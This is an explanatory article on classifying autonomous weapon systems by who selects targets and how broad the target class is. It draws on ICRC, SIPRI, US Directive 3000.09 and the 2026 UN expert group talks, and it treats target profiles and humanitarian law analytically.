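# How to classify battlefield autonomy: dimensions that separate mission-bounded weapons from open-ended ones

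## What separates a mission-bounded weapon from an open-ended one

An autonomous weapon system, popularly called a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes in this class mines, the rapid-firing guns that warships use against incoming missiles, the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike. Once a person has switched on such a weapon, it strikes when a sensor reading, such as heat, shape, weight or a radar signal, matches its target profile, the pattern it treats as a target. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and a pressure mine has no software.

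An attack has three steps. In identification, a person or machine recognises an object as a kind worth attacking, such as a tank. In selection, the person or machine chooses one particular object, this tank and not the one behind it. Engagement is the use of force against it. A soldier with a rifle performs all three. An operator who locks a guided missile onto a tank has performed the first two and leaves only the steering to the missile. The ICRC holds that such automatic steering, like automatic navigation, does not make a weapon autonomous. Selection is therefore the most important step in defining an autonomous weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the capacity to select without human intervention the definitional core.

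Official definitions differ little on human intervention. In a submission to the United Nations, the United States gave its military's definition as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC says "human intervention" instead. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the American text defines an operator as a person, so the judgement it reserves to the operator is human.

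Writers also use three phrases about a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it. The American definition includes a class close to "on the loop", the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, whose operators can override it. These phrases cover only the relation between a person and a weapon at the moment of attack, so a sailor supervising one gun that fires at missiles and a soldier supervising thirty drones spread over a province are both on the loop.

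### Two weapons that fit the same definition

Suppose an air force fires a missile that homes on radar emissions. The crew has confined its search to a box a few kilometres across, around a known air-defence site, and the missile will destroy itself if it finds no radar within ten minutes. Now suppose an infantry unit launches a drone whose software recognises vehicles of every kind, and lets it roam a whole district for four hours. Both weapons select and engage targets without anyone picking the object to strike, so both are autonomous weapon systems, and a yes-or-no definition does not distinguish them.

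Yet the two crews know very different things when they launch. The ICRC argues that this matters because humanitarian law, the law of war, requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Activation is the last moment when the user of an autonomous weapon can be sure of making that judgement, so the ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins then. The user must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes on the ground.

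For the missile, this is manageable. The box can contain only a limited number of radars, and a military radar is a military objective by nature, meaning it remains a lawful kind of target however its owner uses it. The crew can check beforehand whether a civilian airport or weather station also transmits from inside the box. The drone, however, could strike any lorry, bus, tractor or ambulance that drives through the district during the next four hours. A civilian lorry becomes a military objective only through how someone uses it, such as to carry shells, and it may stop being one by the afternoon. The ICRC considers generalised target profiles badly suited to cues of this kind.

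An operator's judgement about a target can become unreliable even if it was sound at first. Ireland's delegate told the UN talks on autonomous weapons on 31 August 2026 that the operator's assessment of the target degrades more as a system operates over longer times and distances (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The missile crew's knowledge is at most ten minutes old, while the drone crew's may be four hours old and concerns places that nobody on the crew had looked at.

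The two weapons differ in degree on several dimensions. If the unit confined the drone to a single bridge for ten minutes, the drone would come close to the missile in area and duration, but it would still attack any vehicle that crossed. If the unit could also watch through the drone's camera and call off a strike, it would have control that the missile crew may not have.

A mission-bounded weapon is one that people have limited, before or during use, to set targets, a set area, a set time and a set task. An open-ended weapon determines what it attacks, where, for how long or to what end, with few or no limits set by people. Most weapons lie somewhere between. The ICRC points out that a human always makes the decision to launch, even where advocates of these weapons describe the machine as deciding. The person who launches an open-ended weapon remains answerable for what it does, which covers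 a much wider range of possible strikes than with a mission-bounded one.

"Mission-bounded" and "open-ended" are not established terms in law or military doctrine. They are shorthand for a distinction that the literature describes in terms of limits, constraints or human control. The ICRC writes of limits on targets, duration and area, and of the "strict constraints" that allow a commander to make an assessment in advance. Diplomats at the UN talks prefer "mission parameters" and "human judgement and control".

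### What the main frameworks limit

Five texts supply most of the vocabulary. In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) jointly published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, which divides control measures into those that restrict the weapon, those that restrict its surroundings and those that keep a person in contact with it. SIPRI followed in 2021 with a study, also led by Boulanin, of the limits that existing humanitarian law imposes. The ICRC set out its own position in May 2021 and restated it at greater length in a position paper. In a working paper for the last round of UN talks (ICRC 2026), it made the same points to governments and asked for a ban on weapons that target people.

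The fourth text is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, reproduces with commentary. It replaced a 2012 version in January 2023, and Sari's 2026 paper still cites the 2023 edition for the American definition. The fifth is the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. The version of 18 December 2025 contains the draft's list of limits.

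| Framework | Standing | Dimensions it names |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC position, 2021 and restated | Proposal for a treaty | Type of target (military objectives by nature, never people); duration, area and scale; situations without civilians; supervision, intervention and deactivation |
| SIPRI and ICRC report, 2020 | Research | Type of target and task; area and time; effects; fail-safes and deactivation; surroundings, chiefly the absence of civilians; supervision and intervention |
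| SIPRI report, 2021 | Legal research | The limits on use, and the type and degree of human–machine interaction, that humanitarian law requires |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Policy binding on the US military | Time frame and area of an engagement; stopping or returning to the operator when the weapon cannot keep within them; operator override in supervised systems; type of target, in deciding which weapons need senior review |
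| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Draft, later changed | Type of target; duration; area; number of engagements; a defined perimeter; changes to mission parameters; deactivation |

Type of target, area and time appear in almost every row. The lists of limits leave out who selects the target because the definitions already cover only weapons that select targets themselves. A scale from tightly bounded to open-ended needs target selection as a separate dimension, since a person can choose the exact object, a small group of objects or only a category.

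The ICRC and SIPRI also consider the weapon's surroundings, above all whether civilians are present. The surroundings don't change how much freedom people have given the weapon, but they do change how much harm that freedom can cause. A four-hour search can use identical settings over open sea and over a market town, but the search over the town puts more civilians at risk.

The frameworks disagree most over who sets the limits. The ICRC would fix some of them by treaty, banning any targeting of people and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. The directive ties time and area to the intentions of commanders and operators, so a limit of thirty seconds and a limit of thirty hours could both satisfy it if the commander intended them. The UN draft asks states to limit or otherwise restrict types of target, duration and area. None of the three gives a figure for duration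 or area.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks date from 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW is a treaty framework that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts later took over, and in 2023 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument would be a treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a report to a preparatory meeting by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the work. He said the group met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. At its second session in 2024 he proposed a "rolling text",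 a draft that guided the remaining two and a half years of work and changed as positions moved.

After the December 2025 version, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair says the group adopted that report by consensus on Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Both can be right, since the chair had proposed that evening to stop the clock. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that all 128 parties had agreed to the text and that it binds none of them.

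Negotiators cut a good deal from the text before September. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States in particular for changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria's delegate complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The limits in the December draft are therefore poor evidence of what states accepted in September, though they are good evidence of what negotiators were considering when it was written.

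The chair's summary of the adopted report characterises the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and lists measures on risk and accountability. States read even these points differently. Türkiye stated its understanding that control does not mean constant direct human control in every phase of use, and that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. That reading allows a well-bounded autonomous weapon but gives little indication of how wide the authorised parameters may be. Russia went further and argued that states should choose the forms of human control for themselves.

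The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, then gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to the News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the parties settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". It also reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, while most countries wanted them. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of treaty negotiations after the September session. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one was still possible.

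### Classifying by capability or by use

The adopted report did settle that the UN characterisation describes a capability. Paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the whole "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with deadly effect while no human operator intervenes. Hours before the adoption, the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that neither the system's primary function nor the purpose for which its maker designed it matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Ireland had earlier called a test based on design a loophole.

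Six years earlier, the United States had suggested another approach in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the same talks. The United States asked whether the concern was with types of weapon or with how people use them, and gave the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks unaided. Under the American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it. The same missile can count as autonomous if the operator identifies no tank and sends it to loiter over an area. A companion statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), accordingly sets out scenarios of use, including one in which the operator has not expressly intended to strike any specific target. American policy is not wholly consistent, however. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets, and the directive also covers guided munitions capable of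 automated target selection. The policy therefore covers weapons based on what they can do, but labels them based on how they are used.

Classifying by capability and classifying by use can give different results for the same model of drone. On one flight, a pilot steers it by video into a truck. On a second, the pilot locks onto a truck and the drone steers itself through the last few hundred metres, which is called terminal guidance. On a third, the unit sends it into a ten-kilometre square to find and strike vehicles by itself. A test of capability puts all three flights in the same class, but a test of use separates the third from the first two.

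A capability test makes sense in a treaty because inspectors, buyers and lawyers who review a weapon before anyone fires it can examine only the machine and its software, and because a manufacturer cannot escape the rules by declaring that customers will always fly it by hand. But the test is broad. Sari argues that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, components might fall under the characterisation merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack, and might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Earlier drafts had required components to be "functionally integrated", which in his view excluded, for example, a military weather station that supplies data a missile battery can do without. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

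Paragraph 25 takes some account of how a weapon is used. One of its sentences concerns targets that the personnel themselves have determined, and delegates debating the draft treated that sentence as an exception to the characterisation.

A weapon's capability does not determine whether it is mission-bounded or open-ended, because most of the limits are not part of the machine. A unit sets the search area and time for each sortie, and may also choose a different mode. An analyst therefore classifies one weapon in one mode on one mission. The drone above is mission-bounded on its first flight and much closer to open-ended on its third. It would be closer still if the unit enlarged the square to a whole province, even with the same software.

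This method is difficult to apply because the evidence is often incomplete. A manufacturer's brochure or a captured drone can show what a system is capable of, but footage of a strike seldom reveals which mode the crew chose, and the search area is recorded only in the mission settings and the orders. Outside analysts can often state a weapon's capabilities with some confidence, but they must infer what the crew told the drone to do, so two careful analysts may classify the same strike differently.

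## Who selects the target

The three drone flights described above differed mainly in how a particular truck became the target. In one the pilot steered into it, in another the pilot locked onto it, and in the third the software found it unaided. These are three of six positions on the target-selection dimension. At one end, a person picks the object and steers the weapon all the way to it. At the other, the weapon selects the object and also determines what counts as a target.

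Many people usually take part in choosing a target before any weapon does. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO narrows a large pool of candidates in stages. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets staff may consider. Intelligence officers locate and describe candidates, and reviewers check whether each is a lawful military objective. Planners then rank the targets that pass. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When a target turns up without warning, staff apply similar criteria faster and less formally.

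The six positions differ in how far people carry this narrowing before a machine takes over. Distinguishing them this way also resolves an ambiguity in the word "selection". If selecting a target includes choosing the category, such as enemy armour, then no autonomous weapon does all the selecting, because a person chose the category. If it means only finding a particular tank, the weapon does all of it, but that definition leaves out the person's contribution. Sari concludes that definitions should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

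### Six ways of dividing the choice

Under manual guidance, a person chooses the target and steers the weapon into it. The pilot of a small drone, for example, watches the target on video from the drone's nose camera and, if a child walks into view, can turn the drone away until almost the moment of impact.

A homing weapon steers itself towards a target that a person has chosen. The AIM-9, an air-to-air missile that follows a heat source, was first used in combat in 1958, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). Soldiers call such a missile "fire and forget" if the crew need do nothing after launch. Drones with terminal guidance work similarly over the last few hundred metres. The person still chooses which object the weapon should hit, but may no longer be able to see it at the moment of impact.

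In a group attack, a person picks a particular group of objects and the weapon divides its strikes among them. CNAS gives the example of the Army Tactical Missile System, an American missile designed to release six smaller munitions over a target group up to 190 miles away. Each munition could search for and attack an armoured vehicle. A commander who fired the missile at a tank company would have chosen the company, but not which of its tanks the munitions hit.

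With approval, software finds a candidate target and a person must agree before the weapon fires. The software may present one object or a ranked list. Many targeting tools suggest targets but are not weapons themselves. Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data before generating an alert, such as when a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Sari classifies such tools as decision-support systems because at least one human decision separates their output from any use of force.

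In a class attack, a person sets only the type of target and the weapon selects the individual objects. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980, searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. The ICRC describes the user of an autonomous weapon as someone who "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. A weapon that fires unless someone vetoes the attack also belongs in this category, because if the operator does nothing, it strikes an object that no person has chosen.

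At the far end of the scale, the weapon also selects the kinds of target. A commander might assign it an aim, such as stopping supplies along a road, and leave it to work out whether to attack fuel trucks, bridges or a repair shop. Or the software might change its own target profile during use until it attacked kinds of object that nobody had listed. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets, so this position mainly marks the end of the scale.

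The order is approximate in the middle. Approval comes after group attack because a machine suggests the target, but an operator who studies each suggestion carefully may exercise more judgement than a commander who orders an attack on a whole formation. The legal difference between homing and class attack is sharper. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They can do this before launch if they have picked a particular tank. The ICRC would have them complete the verification before activation even if they have picked only "tanks". Sari argues instead that the duty attaches to the actual object struck, so verification cannot be complete until someone or something has identified that object. This would mean that part of the verification takes place inside the weapon, which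 is difficult to reconcile with the ICRC's insistence that people must always fulfil these legal obligations.

### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sorts weapons into two main classes by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This class covers group attacks as well as homing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) includes some fire-and-forget missiles in it. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself.

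Operator-supervised weapons are classed as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further human input, even though people can override them. A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun can switch it off, but he does not choose the missile it fires at. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

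The Pentagon's directive requires human judgement for both classes of weapon. According to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive thus allows an attack on a class of targets, provided that people exercise whatever judgement is appropriate to it.

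A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary asking how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change: treating an entire kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Analysts would then have to trace the choice of target across several linked machines, since a sensor in one place might suggest an object and a launcher in another might fire at it.

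Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz gave the best-known defence of drawing the line at target selection in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They argued that a machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another, so asking how autonomous a weapon is only makes sense for a named function. Steering is a poor basis for the definition because militaries have used homing munitions since the Second World War. A definition that included them would cover much of what modern forces already fire and would not isolate what was new. They therefore proposed calling a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages specific targets that no human has decided to engage.

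Autonomous steering has a long history. CNAS counts eight decades of American weapons with autonomous functions, including the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War. But a weapon's age is weak evidence that its kind of autonomy is harmless. Mines are older than guided missiles, yet the person who lays one does not know who or what will set it off. A stronger reason to treat weapons differently when a person selects the target is that someone who has chosen a specific target can investigate it before firing. This reasoning is weaker for groups, since a person may decide to attack a group without having looked at every member.

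### How the UN talks treated groups

Delegates to the UN talks spent much of 31 August 2026 on the question of who selects the target. The December 2025 draft had already settled that an operator does not take a weapon out of the characterisation by setting only the target's parameters (see GGE on LAWS). By August, paragraph 25 contained two sentences about the human role. An inclusion sentence kept a weapon in the characterisation if a person had determined only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". An exclusion sentence took a weapon out if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets for it to engage.

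The dispute was over where to put the word "specific". The chair proposed "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", and Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh supported it, according to a United Nations transcript. Suppose a commander identifies a column of twelve vehicles from the air without establishing what each one is, and one is an ambulance. Under "specific group", the weapon could arguably strike any of the twelve and stay outside the characterisation, because the commander determined the column. "Specific targets" would require the commander to have determined the individual vehicles. Bangladesh argued for this wording because, it said, human control should not end with defining a category.

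The chair said he had chosen his wording deliberately. If people had determined every member individually, he reasoned, the word "group" would add nothing, and the text could refer to a specific target or targets. South Korea and Japan agreed that the word would be redundant in that case. Mexico accepted the reasoning but proposed deleting "group of" so that the exclusion would apply only where people had determined the objects themselves. Austria also preferred to refer only to a specific target or targets.

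The understanding that the chair read out on 4 September also defined a "specific group of targets" as one that the attacking personnel "have themselves determined". His example was a particular formation that they had identified. A category or class, such as tanks rather than a particular tank company, falls under the inclusion sentence when the system determines which objects within it to engage, so the weapon stays inside the characterisation.

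This account comes from an automatic United Nations transcript, which the UN says is not an official record. It matches the earlier debate, in which Mexico's delegate read out the same words about a set of potential targets or their characteristics. But the chair's understanding is not part of paragraph 25. Anyone relying on it should check it against the adopted text in the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

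The following table applies the American definitions and the chair's reading to the six positions.

| Position | What people determine | What the weapon determines | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual guidance | The object and the path to it | Nothing | Neither class | Outside |
| Homing | The object | The path | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Group attack | The group | Which members to strike | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
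| Approval | Whether to strike a suggested object | Which objects to suggest | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if the weapon cannot fire without approval |
| Class attack | The kind of object | Which objects to strike | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if people can override it | Inside |
| Self-defined targets | At most a general aim | The kinds of object and the individual ones | Autonomous | Inside |

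The last column is harder to apply to a weapon with several modes because paragraph 25 combines a test of what the weapon can do with an exclusion based on what the personnel did.

Several states disputed how much should depend on the boundary. Czechia worried that it would automatically cover air defences and the active protection systems on vehicles, which must react to incoming threats very quickly. It wanted the text to take into account what people and machines each do in a particular operation. France pointed out that a weapon outside the characterisation remains subject to humanitarian law, so excluding it leaves no legal gap. Before the session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states not to narrow paragraph 25, because every later provision depends on it. France is right about existing law, but the ICRC is concerned about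 any new rules, such as a limit on duration, which would not apply to a weapon outside the characterisation.

### When the lock moves or the report is old

Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck 600 metres away, and jamming then cuts the video link. Smoke hides the truck for a second. When it clears, the software is following a tractor parked beside the truck. The drone hits the tractor, although no person chose it as the target.

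The drone remains semi-autonomous under the American definition, which depends on what people intend the weapon to engage, so the stray lock is a malfunction. The UN characterisation depends on capability, so a critic could argue that a tracker able to land on a new object is able to select one. That stretches the meaning of "select", which on Sari's account requires alternatives, criteria for choosing among them and a decision. A tracker that drifts does not meet this definition because it has not compared the truck with the tractor.

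The software's response to losing its target is a better guide. If a pilot locks a drone onto a truck and the drone loses it, then flies on to the truck's last position or ditches in a field, the pilot made the only selection and the drone belongs with homing weapons. If it instead searches the picture for the nearest thing that looks like a vehicle and attacks that, it has begun a class attack, even though a person picked the original target. The classification can therefore change during a single flight. The legal position of the person who fired changes too, because they checked the truck but not the tractor the drone might hit instead. Video of the impact would look the same in either case, so an analyst needs the software or test records to tell them apart.

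Suppose a reconnaissance team reports ten tanks in a wood at dawn, and six hours later a commander fires a missile with tank-hunting submunitions at the wood. The commander has determined a particular formation, so on the chair's reading the weapon is outside the characterisation. But the tanks may have left before the missile arrives. If another column of armoured vehicles has stopped in the wood in the meantime, the submunitions will attack that column instead.

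Ireland and Brazil wanted the text to address this problem. Ireland called the exclusion sentence a loophole because it ignored time and distance. The chair responded by proposing to add "and the moment of engagement" to the sentence. He had in mind weapons that lie dormant for a long time after personnel have set their targets.

In the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom objected that nobody fixes the precise moment of engagement for mines, loitering munitions or even precision-guided munitions, and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore said that a crew firing a missile or torpedo cannot specify when it will hit a moving ship. Nigeria had the opposite concern, that the new words might widen the exclusion. The understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September covers who determined the group but does not limit how old that determination may be.

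The British and Singaporean objections are sound about the exact moment of impact, but they do not settle who selected the target in the wood. The commander chose ten particular tanks, but the submunitions cannot recognise those ten, so the weapon is given only a place and a kind of vehicle. If the report is five minutes old, the difference hardly matters, because the tanks in the wood are almost certainly the ones the team saw. If it is six hours old in a mobile battle, the attack is close to a class attack confined to one wood. Who selected the target therefore depends partly on whether the group is still where the commander believes it to be. An analyst should record the age of the report, because the original sighting is not enough to settle the question.

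### Approval that may be nominal

Approval is the position most open to abuse, because a person can press a button without making a choice. Suppose software marks a vehicle on a screen and gives the operator eight seconds to accept or reject it. The operator has no other view of the vehicle and has accepted the last forty suggestions. If the operator accepts this one too, a person has approved the attack, but it is doubtful that the operator selected the target.

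Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* bases this objection on psychology. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and stress or haste pushes them towards automatic reasoning. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, fills gaps with a plausible story and tends to accept whatever answer is offered. In Sharkey's example, an observer who sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck may think they are loading rifles. Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

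Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, uses these findings to grade five levels of control. At the best level, a person with full awareness of the target area deliberates about the target before any attack. Choosing from a list supplied by software could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to consider each target. Sharkey rejects systems in which software selects one target for a person to approve, allows only a short time to veto an attack, or attacks with no human involvement.

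His evidence against single suggestions is an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. As evidence against short veto times, he cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. The experiment is the stronger evidence because it isolates the effect of the interface, though only for cases in which the computer was wrong. The Patriot losses show that a hurried veto can fail to prevent mistaken attacks, but several things went wrong in those incidents, so it is unclear how much of the error came from haste.

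A quick approval may be the last stage of a long human decision. In NATO's procedure, a gunner may take three seconds to confirm that the tank in the sight is the one on the list, after others have spent days establishing that it is a lawful and worthwhile target. If software found the tank moments ago and nobody has examined it, the gunner has to make all of those judgments in the same three seconds. Sari similarly distinguishes automated processes that inform a still-open decision from those that reduce the operator's role to confirmation. Approval time alone is therefore a poor test, and an analyst has to ask what people had established before the suggestion appeared.

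A second reply is that classification and control are separate questions. When delegates raised protection of civilians during the August debate, the chair answered that paragraph 25 covered neither that nor human control, which other paragraphs would address. On this view, a weapon whose operators approve carelessly still has human approval, and their carelessness breaches other duties. This keeps the definition simple, because nobody has to measure an operator's state of mind to classify a missile. But it also lets a manufacturer take a weapon out of the characterisation by adding an approval button that operators press every time.

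The objection has more force than the second reply for placing a weapon on this dimension, because the dimension describes who chooses, and a person who cannot realistically refuse is not choosing. Classifiers can look for Sharkey's conditions for genuine control: the person is aware of the target area at the time of the attack, can notice changes since the planning, thinks actively about the particular attack, has enough time to deliberate, and can suspend the attack quickly.

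Planting wrong suggestions in an exercise, under combat time limits, would test whether operators choose the targets. The refusal rate alone is weaker evidence, because a low rate may mean only that the software is usually right. If operators with eight seconds to decide accept eighteen of twenty civilian vehicles planted as targets, the software is in effect choosing the targets, and the weapon belongs with class attacks even if its manual requires human approval.

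## How broad the class of targets is

In a class attack, a person sets only the kind of target, and the weapon finds the individual objects. The class can be narrow, such as the radar of a particular air-defence system, or broad, such as anything with a warm engine. Its breadth depends on the weapon's target profile and on what else is in the area.

### How a weapon recognises a target

An autonomous weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches its target profile. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises new weapons, contrasts this with artillery. An artillery crew chooses where and when a shell will land, while the user of a profile-based weapon chooses only a description of the target.

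The simplest target profile is a single number, such as the weight that sets off a mine. A common kind of anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kg, while an anti-vehicle mine needs about 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is designed for soldiers, but a pressure plate measures only pressure, so a child or a goat can set it off. Diplomats have argued over such thresholds because they worried that anti-vehicle mines with "sensitive fuzes" could have a profile similar to that of anti-personnel mines.

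Other weapons use richer signals. Some anti-tank munitions respond to the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, some torpedoes to a ship's sound, and some anti-missile guns to a radar signature. Richer signals can reduce the number of unintended objects that match. A weapon programmed with the recorded sounds of individual enemy ships would react to little else.

For image-recognition software, a developer trains a neural network on labelled pictures to give each object it detects a score for each class. The weapon attacks if the score for "tank" passes a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the weapon miss more tanks, especially half-hidden ones, while lowering it makes the weapon attack more tractors. People may be unable to tell which features of the picture produced a match, and a false match may not look like a tank to a human. Article 36 concludes that testers must try such a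 weapon on things it is not meant to attack. If they tried an engine-heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and told a commander that it targets armoured vehicles, the commander would not know that it also strikes buses.

### From one radar type to anything that moves

| Target class | Military targets that fit | Others that may fit | What makes a match a lawful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of radar | One kind | Very few | What the object is |
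| One model of tank | One kind | Wrecks, museum pieces | What the object is |
| Armoured vehicles | Many models | Armoured ambulances, some tracked machinery | Mostly what the object is |
| Any vehicle | All vehicles, armoured or not | Cars, buses, tractors, ambulances | For most vehicles, how someone is using them |
| Any person | All enemy fighters | Civilians, wounded and surrendering soldiers | The person's status and conduct at that moment |
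| Anything that moves | Nearly everything mobile | Nearly everything mobile, including livestock | Differs from object to object |

Three quantities tend to rise together down this table, and writers often treat them as one. The least troubling is the number of kinds of military object that fit the target profile. A missile that homes on every military radar in the enemy's inventory has a broad class in this sense, but if few civilian transmitters resemble those radars, the breadth mostly gives the crew more useful targets.

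A narrow class of targets can still include many civilian objects. Suppose a militia mounts machine guns on one model of pickup, and the weapon's target profile is that model. Most of those pickups in the area may belong to farmers.

Finally, whether a matching object is a lawful target may depend on circumstances. A weapon might never confuse one design of bridge with anything else, but the same bridge could be a lawful target at noon, when an enemy column is about to cross, and a civilian object by evening.

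A class's label can hide how broad the class is. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) sorts the vehicles in its drone videos into heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured military cars, and trucks. The first group includes artillery and rocket launchers as well as tanks, so it covers the widest range of military equipment. It probably overlaps least with civilian vehicles, while the truck group, which includes fuel and general-purpose trucks, probably overlaps most. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detection software on military footage and merged its many labels into one "vehicle" class. The labels merged from one civilian dataset included ambulances, fire engines, bicycles and hot-air balloons.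 This was convenient for a laboratory comparison, but a weapon with the same class would treat all of these things as targets.

### Military by nature or by use

Under humanitarian law, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there, and a bridge by its purpose if the enemy is about to cross it.

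The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, mainly because the user's judgement at activation must still hold when the weapon strikes, and a requisitioned lorry may have lost its military status by then. Objects that are military by purpose are even harder to judge, since a commander has to work out how the enemy intends to use them. Under the law, attackers must also presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally devoted to civilian purposes is civilian, and a target profile that either matches or fails to match has little capacity to register doubt.

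The ICRC adds that sensors can usually distinguish objects that are military by nature more easily from civilian ones. A weapon searching for the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to react to a merchant ship, but one searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Armed forces already stay close to the proposed limit, mostly using autonomous weapons against incoming missiles, radars and warships, and usually away from civilians. But the ICRC sees them broadening the types of target, notably with loitering munitions, and wants the limit agreed before they go further.

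The timing argument is strong for requisitioned lorries but weaker as a general rule. An object's nature is a more stable guide than its use, but not a perfectly stable one. Destroying a burnt-out tank offers no advantage, so the wreck fails the second test although it still looks like a tank. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature also leaves some overlap with civilian objects. An army's own lorries are arguably military by nature, yet many share a chassis with commercial models. The ICRC acknowledges this problem in its account of indiscriminate attacks. It says that activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier is unlawful where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, even though the troop carrier is a proper target.

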